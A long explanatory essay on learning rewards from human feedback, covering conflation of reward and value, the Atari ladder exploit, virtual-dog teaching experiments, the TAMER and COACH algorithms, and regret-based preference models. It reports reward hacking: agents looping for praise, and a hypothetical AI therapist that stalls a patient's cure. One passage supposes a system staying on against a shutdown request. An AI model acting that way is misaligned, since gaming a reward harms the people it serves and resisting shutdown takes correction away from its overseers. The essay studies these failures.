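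Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this. It assumes that the degree of conflation never falls below some fixed positive minimum, whatever M and ε are. Then, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the learned reward has a true average of −1. This holds whatever caused the conflation. The proof, in the paper's extended version, uses loose bounds, so for a degree of 7% it requires M above about 1,800, although the table shows that 20 can be enough.

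### How a rater's foresight becomes a reward

Theorem 2 describes one possible cause. The rater judges clips by bootstrapped return, which includes the value of the state where the clip ends, while the algorithm assumes partial return. The theorem makes several further assumptions:

- Each comparison shows two single steps that start from the same state.
- The comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states.
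- The supply of verdicts is unlimited.
- The reward model can give each state any number.

Under these conditions the learned reward equals the rater's value function plus a constant, so if the rater's values are correct, the degree of conflation is 100%.

To see why, suppose a rater compares two clips that start at the waypoint. In one the agent goes to the goal, and in the other it stays put. The starting state contributes the same amount to both clips, so only the difference between the final states' values matters, and it is 1.19. By the logistic formula, the rater picks the clip that reaches the goal only about 77% of the time.

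That verdict is mild for an agent that is wasting time, but it makes sense. After one step of staying at the waypoint, the agent can still go to the goal on the next, so it has lost only the waypoint's penalty of 1 and a little time. But the algorithm treats the verdicts as rewards, so it assigns a step at the waypoint a reward only 1.19 lower than a step at the goal. The rater assumed the agent would move on when judging the waypoint, but an agent trained on the resulting reward stays there indefinitely.

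Comparisons between waiting in the common state and reaching the waypoint show why the theorem needs unlimited data. The values differ by 18.6, so the formula predicts that the rater will choose waiting about once in 120 million comparisons. A real set of verdicts would show that the waypoint is better than the common state, but would give little information about how much better.

Theorem 3 applies this to the three-state model. If the rater's values are correct and the comparisons are the kind Theorem 2 requires, the trained agent averages −1 for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With a 1-in-100 chance of leaving the common state, M only has to exceed about 1.01. Theorem 3 holds for almost any prize because the conflation is complete, whereas Theorem 1 needs very little conflation but a large and rare prize. Marklund and colleagues expect the algorithm to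 learn a mixture of reward and value from longer clips, but Theorem 3 doesn't cover that case.

These results are consistent with the theorem on shaping, which allows a designer to use value as a potential without changing the best policy, because a shaping bonus rewards a change of state, while a conflated reward rewards being in one. In the three-state model, a shaping bonus based on value would give the agent 18.6 for reaching the waypoint and nothing for staying there. A fully conflated reward gives it 18.6 for every step it spends there. A reward made of exact advantages would also get the agent moving, because it would give the agent -1.19 for each step it stayed at the waypoint.

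### Fragile environments and the AI therapist

Marklund and colleagues use their model to derive two conditions under which conflation is dangerous. The agent can't often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit other states that have a high value but a reward well below average.

Whether staying at the waypoint is the best policy depends on how rarely the agent can reach the goal. If the agent had an even chance of leaving the common state at each step, instead of 1 in 100, it could reach the goal every four steps on average. Staying at the waypoint would then be the best policy only if the degree of conflation were above about 63%.

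Outside the three-state model, the conditions are only an informal guide, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general result to future work. They also say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

Their main practical example is a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks again and again. In exposure therapy, a therapist exposes the patient to a thought that triggers a compulsion and asks them to resist the compulsion, at first perhaps for a minute and later for longer. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on choices between transcripts of sessions with professional therapists. The model will probably reward short abstentions, because they are a step towards recovery. But a cured patient no longer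 needs the therapist, and the rewards stop. An AI that maximizes the learned reward might therefore keep the patient practising short abstentions and never move on to the longer ones a cure requires.

The three-state model suggests a slightly different failure. If the learned reward closely tracked value, longer abstentions would earn more than short ones because the patient is nearer to recovery. The therapist would then earn the most reward by stalling just before the cure, much as the Atari agent stopped on the top rung. This delay might be harder to notice. Marklund and colleagues expect a responsible provider that discovered the stalling to fix it, but they worry that the AI would then stall at another intermediate step, which would need its own fix.

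They apply the same reasoning to shutting an AI system down. If a person wants the system to switch off and the reward model gives credit for preparatory steps, the system might stay on to keep taking those steps.

### Did human foresight put the agent on the ladder?

Marklund and colleagues present the ladder as a real case of conflation. The predicted reward shown in the video is high while the agent moves up the ladder, and the agent can return to the top rung any number of times. The goal is much harder to revisit than the ladder. They say it can't be revisited at all because the game ends with the level, but the game continues to another level.

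The policy that stalls on the ladder comes from Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with frozen reward models, which almost certainly learned from synthetic verdicts. In his lecture notes, Van Roy attributes the policy to human choices that Christiano and colleagues collected. He says the raters liked seeing the agent near the key, and the algorithm wrongly treated their foresight as a reward. But Montezuma's Revenge was not among the games in Christiano and colleagues' study.

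The frozen reward model for Montezuma's Revenge was almost certainly trained with the synthetic rater, though Ibarz and colleagues do not say so outright. They froze the model from the best of several runs, but they had only one human-trained reward model per game. They also say that the frozen models came from successful runs, and in Montezuma's Revenge the training with human raters failed. The synthetic rater compared clips by points, so it called two scoreless clips a tie even if one of them ended a single step short of the key.

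Theorem 2 therefore can't explain the ladder, because it assumes a rater who looks ahead. Theorem 1 might still describe what happened next, because it only requires the reward function to include some value, whatever its source.

Fitting a reward model to clips can produce this effect even if the rater does nothing to cause it. Christiano and colleagues noticed it in their robotics tasks, where 1,400 synthetic comparisons gave slightly better results than the true reward. They suggested this may be because the procedure "assigns positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward".

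A verdict on a clip of 25 steps doesn't show which step earned the points. Suppose an agent always takes the key five steps after it reaches the top of the ladder. Of the 25 possible clips that include the moment at the top, 20 also include the key. That moment therefore appears mostly in winning clips, and a reward model can fit the verdicts fairly well by giving it part of the credit. The other five clips, which end before the agent takes the key, would correct this, but a training set of a few thousand comparisons may include very few of them. Judging single frames would remove the problem, but Christiano and colleagues found that in their robotics tasks they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

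Ibarz and colleagues similarly say that an agent can exploit badly timed rewards. They found that the learned rewards matched the score less well over short stretches than over long ones. DeepMind (2020) published a collection of about 60 cases in which AI systems satisfied the literal specification of a task but not its purpose. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, includes the ladder and explains that the reward comes too soon, for a move that only "seems to lead to" the key.

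The word "seems" points to another kind of error. The list describes the failures in Private Eye and Hero as rewards for actions that look as if they will catch a suspect or hit a spider, but don't. A shot that just misses a spider is not a step towards hitting it, so the reward model probably scored a near miss as a hit. That is an error about what happened, not about means and ends. Marklund and colleagues make this distinction for Private Eye, where they count the pacing below the window as conflation but treat the failed jumps as a separate phenomenon.

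Human knowledge of how to play may also have entered the training in another way. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues paired each clip from the beginner agent's first 500 comparisons with a random clip from an expert's game, and the program recorded the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 verdicts without asking any rater. An expert clip on the ladder would be recorded as better than a beginner's clip even if neither earned a point, and the expert was on the ladder because the key was at the top. The automatic verdicts improved results in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, the three games where the frozen models later failed. In Private Eye, training on comparisons without these verdicts seriously hurt results, so the successful run that produced that game's frozen model probably included them.

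No experiment has separated these explanations. A simple test would be to train one reward model with the automatic verdicts and one without, freeze both, and train agents on each. If agents got stuck on the ladder with both models, the expert's clips could not be the main cause.

### States that the verdicts never covered

A frozen reward model can also fail because it has too little data about some situations. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) followed up the frozen-model experiments using synthetic verdicts that assumed partial return, so no human judgement, including foresight, could influence them.

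One of their tasks was to make a simulated robot called HalfCheetah run. They varied how long the original agent practised between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original agent got better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward did worse. The researchers think a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the stages between falling over and running well, where a new agent has to begin.

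Their other task was a small world of two rooms in which the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents spent most of their time in the inner room, so the data included little from the outer room, and the neural network wrongly gave parts of it a high reward. Some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to no reward. The researchers then averaged the rewards of five networks, which left fewer wrongly high rewards because the networks made different errors. With the averaged reward, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

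Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, so their frozen models may have had the same weakness. This explanation doesn't fit the ladder perfectly, because the expert's games must have included the ladder, though they may not have shown an agent waiting at the top. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause as theirs.

### Correcting the agent as it learns

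Ibarz and colleagues had a practical answer to the ladder problem, whatever its cause, which was to keep collecting human feedback during training. They found persistent exploits only when they froze the reward model. When the rater kept judging clips, the score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, but it recovered. Once the agent began spending much of its time on an exploit, the exploit appeared in the clips and the rater could mark it down.

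Christiano and colleagues had also concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns. They tested collecting all the synthetic comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and repeated the same long volley endlessly.

This works well for an agent stuck on a ladder, since almost any clip will show the problem, but less well for an exploit that takes up little of the agent's time. Under the longest schedule in Ibarz and colleagues' study, a rater judged about 50 pairs of clips per 100,000 steps at the start and about five by the end. Human judgments also arrived in batches about every six hours, and the agent took more than a million steps between batches.

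Continuing feedback also doesn't give the developer a reward function they can use later without supervision. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a reward model can train only the agent it was trained alongside, the method has really learned a policy, with the reward model as an aid, rather than a reward function. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward with a different agent or a better learning algorithm.

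Some corrected reward functions still work after they are frozen. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how researchers repaired reward functions using feedback and then trained new agents on them. The new agents came close to the best possible results in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and a pandemic. In the blood-sugar task, however, they did worse when they trained for much longer than the agent used to make the repairs. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as that agent.

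The reward pits show a more basic limit of continuing feedback, which can correct a reward only if the rater disagrees with it. They appeared even in runs where human raters gave feedback throughout. Suppose the reward model scores a clip of an agent at the top of the ladder three points above a clip of an agent elsewhere in the room. The synthetic rater marks the two clips as a tie because neither agent earned points. Ignoring the allowance for random answers, the fitting penalty is then about 1.55, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal, so the program brings the scores closer together. A human rater who likes to see the agent near the key chooses the ladder clip, so the penalty is only 0.05 and the program barely changes the scores.

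A clip of less than two seconds gives such a rater little reason to choose differently, because an agent that has just reached the top of the ladder can look the same as one that has been there for an hour.

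## Training a virtual dog with praise and scolding

The Atari raters judged clips of a second or two and saw little of what their approval led to. A teacher who keeps watching one learner respond is more likely to notice when praise has the wrong effect. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested such teachers with a virtual dog. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) added experiments, bringing the total number of participants to more than 700.

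The researchers wanted to know whether people use praise and scolding as rewards and punishments or as messages about which actions are right and wrong. Suppose parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. If they mean the candy as a reward, they expect him to conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. If they mean it as a message, they expect him to conclude that using the toilet must be right, since his parents gave him candy for it.

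A single action can't distinguish these accounts, because a child who wants candy and a child who wants to do the right thing both use the toilet. The accounts predict different behavior when a task has several steps and the learner can repeat some of them.

### A loop that pays

The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and its house is at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are a garden, and the others form a path up the left side and along the top. Participants had to teach the dog to follow the path into the house and keep out of the garden, so the correct route is up, up, right, right.

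After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider, which the researchers converted to numbers. A mild electric shock counted as −1, scolding as −0.5, doing nothing as 0, praise as 0.5 and a few treats as 1.

Suppose an owner gives a dog a reward of 0.5 for each step towards the house, −0.25 for each step back along the path and 1 for going in. If the dog is next to the house, steps back and then steps forward again, it gets −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25. The dog is then back where it started and can repeat the two steps for another 0.25.

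| What the dog does | Steps | Total feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight into the house | 4 | 2.50 |
| Makes one round trip, then goes in | 6 | 2.75 |
| Makes ten round trips, then goes in | 24 | 5.00 |
| Never goes in | No end | Grows without limit |

A dog that treats the feedback as a message learns that forward is right and back is wrong, so it goes into the house, while a dog that tries to collect praise goes back and forth forever. Ho and colleagues call this kind of loop a positive reward cycle. They prove that an algorithm that maximizes feedback will not settle on the behaviour the teacher wants if a loop earns more reward than that behaviour and the teacher's feedback stays the same.

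The dog goes back and forth forever only if it also cares enough about later praise. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, this loop is worth about 12.3 to a dog next to the house, while going in is worth 1. With a factor of 0.75, the loop is worth only about 0.3, so the dog goes in. In this example, the dog's choice changes at a factor of about 0.9.

The owner could remove the loop by scolding a step back as heavily as she praises a step forward, or by giving no feedback until the dog is in the house. Feedback equal to the advantages would also work, but people like to praise a correct step, which raises the feedback for that step above zero. The agent in the corridor had the same problem when it got 2 for a step to the right and 0 for a step to the left.

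### How people rated single steps

In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the steps covered every possible move. The researchers could therefore add up the praise and scolding a person would give for any route, including a six-step loop along the path, down through the garden and back to the start.

Four praises and two scoldings would make that loop worth 1. The participants' feedback made it worth 1.20 on average. When asked, 35 of the 39 participants said a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. Thirty-six of them had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat, according to the participants' own judgements of what dogs like.

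Most participants followed one of two patterns. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the message account predicts. Another 16 praised almost any step that kept the dog on the path, even one away from the house. This makes a loop even easier, because the dog can earn praise in both directions. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first.

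Another possible reason is that the instructions set two goals, getting the dog into the house and keeping the garden free of paw prints. Someone who praises a dog for walking the wrong way along the path may be praising it for staying out of the garden. That praise would express part of the objective, but the dog would not learn from it which way to go.

Physical feedback might seem more like a reward to collect, and verbal feedback more like a message, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new participants and two scales. One scale was only physical, from a shock to a biscuit, and the other only verbal, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, with 36 of 40 people creating a loop on the physical scale and 35 of 40 on the verbal one.

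### Do teachers stop paying for the loop?

These teachers could not see a dog exploit them, and a sensible teacher might start with generous praise and withdraw it later. In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. They believed it was learning from them, but its behaviour followed a script. The dog improved until it made no mistakes on days six and seven, then walked the six-step loop through the garden on day eight.

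By then the teachers praised correct steps less, but the loop was still worth 0.67 on average. With 41 new participants and seven perfect days instead of two, its average value fell to 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. So people do wean a learner off praise, but slowly, and they were still clearly praising the correct steps along the path after a week without a mistake.

The virtual dogs in the last three experiments actually learned from feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, divided among six learning programs. Four programs maximized expected feedback, and two treated feedback as evidence of which steps the teacher considered correct. Participants trained the dog for ten game days of up to ten steps each, and the researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the dog did on its own afterwards.

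All the programs learned to stay on the path. People easily taught the two message-reading programs to go into the house too, but often failed with the programs that maximized feedback. With those, the dog would walk up to the house and turn round. Programs that could plan ahead maximized feedback better, and people had less success teaching them. The result was the same when the dog was replaced by a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

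The teachers did not cut their praise when the learner exploited it. Praise declined over the ten days, but no faster for the programs that maximized feedback than for the others. In one experiment, the programs that planned ahead got slightly more praise for steps along the path than those that learned by trial and error. In another, the programs that maximized feedback got more praise for the steps closest to the house than those that treated feedback as a message.

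The researchers simulated a better teacher, which scolded the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards and gave a large reward only when it entered the house from the path. This teacher successfully trained all six programs, including those that treated feedback as a message.

### What an algorithm does with "good dog"

If people won't change their feedback, developers can change how an algorithm uses it, as they had been trying to do for some years before the dog experiments. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) studied people who trained a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The robot treated feedback as a reward for what it had just done, but people also gave feedback to guide what it would do next.

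This kind of guidance is easy to misread. If the dog has strayed into the garden and turns to face the path, its owner may say "good dog" to encourage it to come out. An algorithm that applies praise only to past actions would credit the step into the garden. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people could give it guidance, and in a second study it learned significantly better on several measures. They later added a separate button for encouragement, and people then used the ordinary feedback less often for that purpose.

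*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a system that learns to predict how much praise each action would get in each situation and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't treat feedback as a reward to accumulate, so it ignores any praise that might come later. When a dog trained this way is standing next to the house, the predicted feedback is 1 for going in and −0.25 for stepping back, so it goes in.

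Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer considers an action's long-term effects before praising it. The feedback therefore already reflects the action's long-term value, and an agent that also adds up future feedback counts that value twice.

Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris, where a bad placement can cause trouble much later. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Some other methods eventually reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred.

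Other developers had protected their systems less deliberately. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) observe that earlier systems for learning from human feedback all discounted future reward more heavily than usual. Thomaz and Breazeal, for example, used a discount factor of 0.75 per step, whereas reinforcement learning with a programmed reward rarely uses less than 0.9. Knox and Stone's explanation is that people tend to give more praise than punishment, which creates loops of behavior that earn net reward, and heavy discounting keeps the agent from pursuing them. They had named this the "positive circuits" problem in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

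They also found that an agent can value future praise without getting stuck if the task continues after it reaches the goal. In the example, suppose the dog returns to the start each time it enters the house and keeps earning. Walking straight there earns 2.5 in four steps, or about 0.63 per step, while going back and forth earns only 0.13 per step. Entering the house no longer ends the praise, so going back and forth is no longer the better choice. This worked well in several of their user studies, but the problem came back when the agent updated its estimates mainly for situations close to its current one. It also requires that the agent can get back to the goal quickly, which was impossible in Marklund and colleagues' three-state model.

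An agent that looks ahead has an advantage over TAMER. TAMER learns what the trainer wants it to do in each situation, but not why, so it could fail like the agent that kept pushing against the new wall in the corridor.

Ho and colleagues' message-reading programs share this limitation. Each starts with all 2,592 possible rules for which way to go from each tile and uses feedback to infer which one the teacher has in mind. In the simpler program, every rule starts equally likely, and one "good dog" multiplies the odds that a step is correct by about 2.7. From the starting tile, the dog can go only up or right, so praise for going up raises the probability that up is correct from 50% to 73%, and a second "good dog" raises it to 88%. Praise for later steps does not change this probability, so going in a loop has no advantage.

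### The same step from a good dog and a bad dog

TAMER and the message-reading programs are built on the assumption that a step deserves the same feedback whoever takes it. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people's feedback also depends on the learner. Their participants also trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing forbidden tiles. The researchers told each participant that the dog was "good", "alright" or "bad" at the task, and showed them what that meant. Good dogs took the shortest permitted route, alright dogs took a detour and bad dogs walked straight across the forbidden tiles.

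Each dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for the first step, on a scale from −50 to 50. On average, people praised the bad dogs (9.8), which usually did worse, and scolded the alright dogs (−18.3) and the good dogs (−10.8).

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an advantage that compares an action with what the learner usually does. The advantage in the corridor example, and the regret that Knox and colleagues later proposed for pairwise comparisons, instead compare it with the best available action. Suppose the shortest route is worth 8 to the teacher, the detour 6 and the walk across the forbidden tiles 2. The detour is 2 worse than the best route for every dog. Compared with what each dog usually does, it is 4 better for the bad dog, no different for the alright dog and 2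 worse for the good dog.

The results fit that idea for the good and bad dogs, but not for the alright dogs, which should have received feedback near zero but were clearly scolded. Their teachers may have compared the dogs' behavior with the best route, or lost patience with a dog that wasn't improving. The experiment also can't show whether people praised the bad dog because it had improved or because they thought a bad dog needed encouragement.

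The researchers built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It treats "good dog" as a sign that the step was better than usual, and makes the dog more likely to repeat it. Scolding makes the step less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the step's advantage over the dog's current behaviour, COACH converges to a policy that no small change would improve, though a very different policy might still be better.

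The algorithms also differ in how they respond when a teacher gradually praises a step less, as people did in the dog experiments.

| Learner | Effect of "good dog" | Effect of weaker praise for the same step later |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback maximizer | Adds 0.5 to what the dog can collect by taking this step | Makes the step, and any loop that includes it, less attractive |
| TAMER | Moves the praise it expects for this step towards 0.5 | Lowers the expected praise, perhaps below that of another action |
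| Message reader | Makes it more likely that the step is correct | Makes it more likely again, by less |
| COACH | Makes the dog more likely to repeat the step | Makes it more likely again, by less |

MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with TAMER on a small wheeled robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove off. One reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so its predicted reward for staying still fell below that for moving.

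COACH doesn't have this fault. It learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the simpler ones. But the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the test doesn't show how well COACH would work for other trainers.

### Thirty-six opinions on a wrong answer

Even when people agree on the objective, they may disagree about what counts as progress. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot playing the card game Set. Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill. The player must find three cards that are either all the same or all different on each of these features. Each board had 12 cards and only one correct set.

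The robot made scripted mistakes before finding the correct set, and people scored each attempt from 1 to 10. Nearly everyone gave the correct set a 10, and its average score was 9.87. Wrong answers averaged 4.20, and their scores varied widely because people gave partial credit for different things. Nine people considered only how many of the three cards belonged to the correct set, seven considered only how many features followed the rule, and 20 considered both. An attempt with two of the right cards could break the rule on every feature, while an attempt with none of the right cards could follow it on three of the four features.

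The researchers did the training only after the sessions. They fitted a formula to each person's scores, used it to score 10 million simulated attempts on smaller boards, and trained a neural network on the results. They then tested each network on finding the set in 1,000 new boards. Accuracy averaged 63% and ranged from 3.2% to 100%, compared with about 2% for guessing. People who knew more about machine learning or the game did not produce significantly better networks.

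A formula that credits either kind of progress still scores the correct set highest, so a network that learned it perfectly would always choose correctly. The weak networks therefore probably failed because some ways of giving partial credit are harder to learn from, even though the objective is the same.

### Habit or inability?

Before the first experiment, the researchers asked the dog trainers to describe the task in their own words. Of the 16 who went on to praise almost any step along the path, 11 mentioned getting the dog to the house. But their feedback didn't express that objective in a form a feedback-maximizing learner could use. By default, people comment on the learner's steps and expect it to understand what the comments are for.

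The habit may extend beyond teaching. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect punishments that convey a message without harming the offender to work as well as punishments that do harm.

The dog experiments can't show whether people are able to give other kinds of feedback, because the researchers asked for feedback after every step, which invites comments on steps. They told participants that the dog would learn from the feedback, but not that some dogs would try to collect as much praise as possible. A dog that keeps turning back at the door could easily look confused, and a kind teacher might praise it more warmly the next time it approached, rewarding it further for repeating the loop.

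Ho and colleagues leave open whether people would adapt in other circumstances. A direct test would be to tell teachers that the dog is collecting praise, show them the loop, and ask them to praise only what they want for its own sake.

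## A delivery van on a grid: do raters score results or decisions?

The dog trainers set their own standards for praise, so nobody could calculate what a step was worth to them. In their 2022 study of clip comparisons, Knox and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every rater the same price list. The researchers could then calculate any clip's partial return and regret, and check which better predicted the raters' choices.

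### Two cars and a wall

Two imaginary clips of a fast car near a brick wall show how much the two measures can differ. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall.

Suppose a scrape scores −5 points and a crash −100. The first clip ends before the car crashes, so its partial return is 0. The second clip includes a scrape, so its partial return is −5. A rater who counts only what happens in the clip should prefer the car that is about to crash. Christiano and colleagues' instructions to their raters suggest the same choice.

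Regret gives the opposite answer. The first driver was safe and could have stayed safe, but now faces a loss of 100, so the regret is 100. The second driver was already in trouble and took the best way out, so the regret is 0. Knox and colleagues suspected that most readers would prefer the second clip. To get data on people's preferences, they ran an experiment with a delivery van on a grid.

### The van and its raters

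The raters watched a yellow van drive around a town laid out as a ten-by-ten grid. Each move takes the van one cell up, down, left or right, and costs $1 on white road or $2 on brick. A coin in a cell adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. Coins never disappear, but at best they cancel the cost of driving, so the van can't make money by circling. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50, and both end the trip.

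Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told participants that the goal was the best financial outcome for the van. Participants first drove the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then made two trips in the test town. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers left out the "can't tell" answers.

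They had designed the town so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This made the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that raters recognise the best action.

A quiz at the end checked whether participants understood the task. One question asked for the goal of this world. Participants who ticked "To maximize profit" got full marks, but those who also ticked "To get to a specific location" got half. The destination matters because reaching it pays $50, so the question in effect tested whether people could tell the end from the means.

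The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for doing too badly in the quiz and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a van that hit a sheep to one that didn't. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences, so the results describe the third of participants who best understood what they were supposed to want.

### How well each model predicts a choice

The researchers scored each preference model with −log P, the penalty that reward learning uses. They used the true price list, adjusted only its overall scale for each model, and tested the predictions on held-out answers. The last column converts the average penalty into a typical probability.

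| Model | Average penalty | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Best-fitting mix of both ingredients | 0.548 | 58% |

The gap between partial return and regret is tiny for any single answer, but it adds up over 1,812 answers. If the answers were independent, they would be about 10³⁷ times as likely under the regret model as under partial return, so there is little doubt that regret fits these raters better. But neither model comes close to predicting what a particular person will choose. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because any of these models has a loss of at least 0.69 on every "same" answer.

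The size of the gap also depends on the clips. Knox and colleagues picked many pairs for which the two models predict opposite choices, because those pairs are the most informative. With clips from ordinary training, the models would probably agree more often and the gap would be smaller.

In a second analysis, which did not depend on the choice of formula, the researchers took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, either $1 or $2. Raters tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. If they had counted only the money in the clip, the change in prospects should not have affected their answers.

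A clip's score is a weighted mix of three quantities: the value of the cell where the van starts, the money the van earns or loses on the way, and the value of the cell where it ends. Each preference model corresponds to a particular set of weights, and the best-fitting weights show what the raters took into account.

| | Value at the start | Rewards in the clip | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
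| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret with the sign reversed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to the raters | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

The raters gave a clip almost full credit for where it ended, but adjusted for where it began only about half as much as regret does, so a van got some credit just for starting next to the destination. This puts the raters about midway between regret and Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return. In the corridor example, clip C showed an agent that wasted two steps near the goal, and clip D showed one that made good progress from further back. The fitted weights predict that a rater would choose D about 55% of the time.

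*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites the finding as a reason not to simulate raters who judge short clips by partial return, and compares complete runs instead. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots. Assmus and colleagues accept that raters look ahead, but think they imagine how the agent in the clip will continue, rather than how a perfect agent would.

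### Good decisions and lucky results

The study leaves open whether raters with goals of their own would judge the same way, because the researchers taught these raters the objective, including the exact dollar amounts. The results are useful for showing how people turn a known objective into choices, but they don't show that anyone could recover an unknown objective from those choices. They also can't rule out the simpler explanation that raters disliked seeing the van double back, whatever the cost, which would often lead to the same answers as calculating regret.

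The van study shows that raters look beyond the clip, but it can't show whether they score decisions or expected results. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing in the 2022 town happened by chance. When the effect of every move is certain, a clip's regret equals the drop in the van's expected total, so a rater who scores decisions and a rater who scores expected results will agree about every pair.

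To separate results from decisions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a town with tunnels, where a van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random. Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination, so driving there is worth $50 − $10 = $40. Entering a tunnel instead costs the usual $1. Half the time the van would come out one move from the destination, where driving the rest of the way is worth $49, and half the time it would hit a sheep and lose $50. On average, the tunnel is worth −$1.50.

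Suppose a clip shows a van that takes the tunnel and comes out by the destination. Its prospects rise from $40 to $49 at a cost of $1, a net gain of $8, while a van that drives one cell along the road gains nothing. A rater who scores results should prefer the tunnel, but one who scores decisions should object to it strongly, because taking it loses $41.50 on average.

Knox and colleagues' lottery ticket is a simpler case. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, so buying it loses $1 on average. A clip of someone buying a winning ticket has a partial return of $999,998, which is higher than that of any clip of someone who kept their $2. The regret of buying is $1 whether the ticket wins or not.

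Raters who score results still reveal their objective, since preferring the winning clip shows that they like money. An agent could learn from that rating that winning is good, then find out for itself that tickets hardly ever win. The trouble starts if the reward model rewards buying a ticket instead of winning. A rater who marks down the purchase has already combined the objective with a belief about the odds, so a wrong belief would affect the rating too.

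Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge. Later experiments tested this idea.

### Whether a gamble is worth taking

A more serious drawback of judging by results concerns identifiability. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited verdicts on every possible pair of clips would always be enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the rater's own. They prove that the regret model is identifiable and that the partial return model is not always identifiable.

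One proof uses a single choice between a safe option that yields 0 and a risky option that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. If the prize is 11, the risky option is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, it is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should choose the safe option.

Suppose the raters make no mistakes. There are only three possible clips, and the verdicts on them are as follows.

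| | Prize of 11 (take the gamble) | Prize of 9 (play safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who scores results | Winning beats safe, safe beats losing | Winning beats safe, safe beats losing |
| Rater who scores decisions | Winning and losing tie, and both beat safe | Safe beats both, and winning and losing tie |

The first rater's answers are the same in both cases, so an algorithm could not learn from them whether to gamble, however many it had. Preferences between outcomes show which outcome people like more, but not how much more. Economists have known since von Neumann and Morgenstern's work in the 1940s that people reveal how much more only when they choose between gambles, as a rater who scores decisions does.

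In principle, an algorithm could infer the size of the prize from how often raters make mistakes. If raters err in the way the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, they will prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. But this would take an enormous number of comparisons, and people would have to err at exactly the rate the formula predicts.

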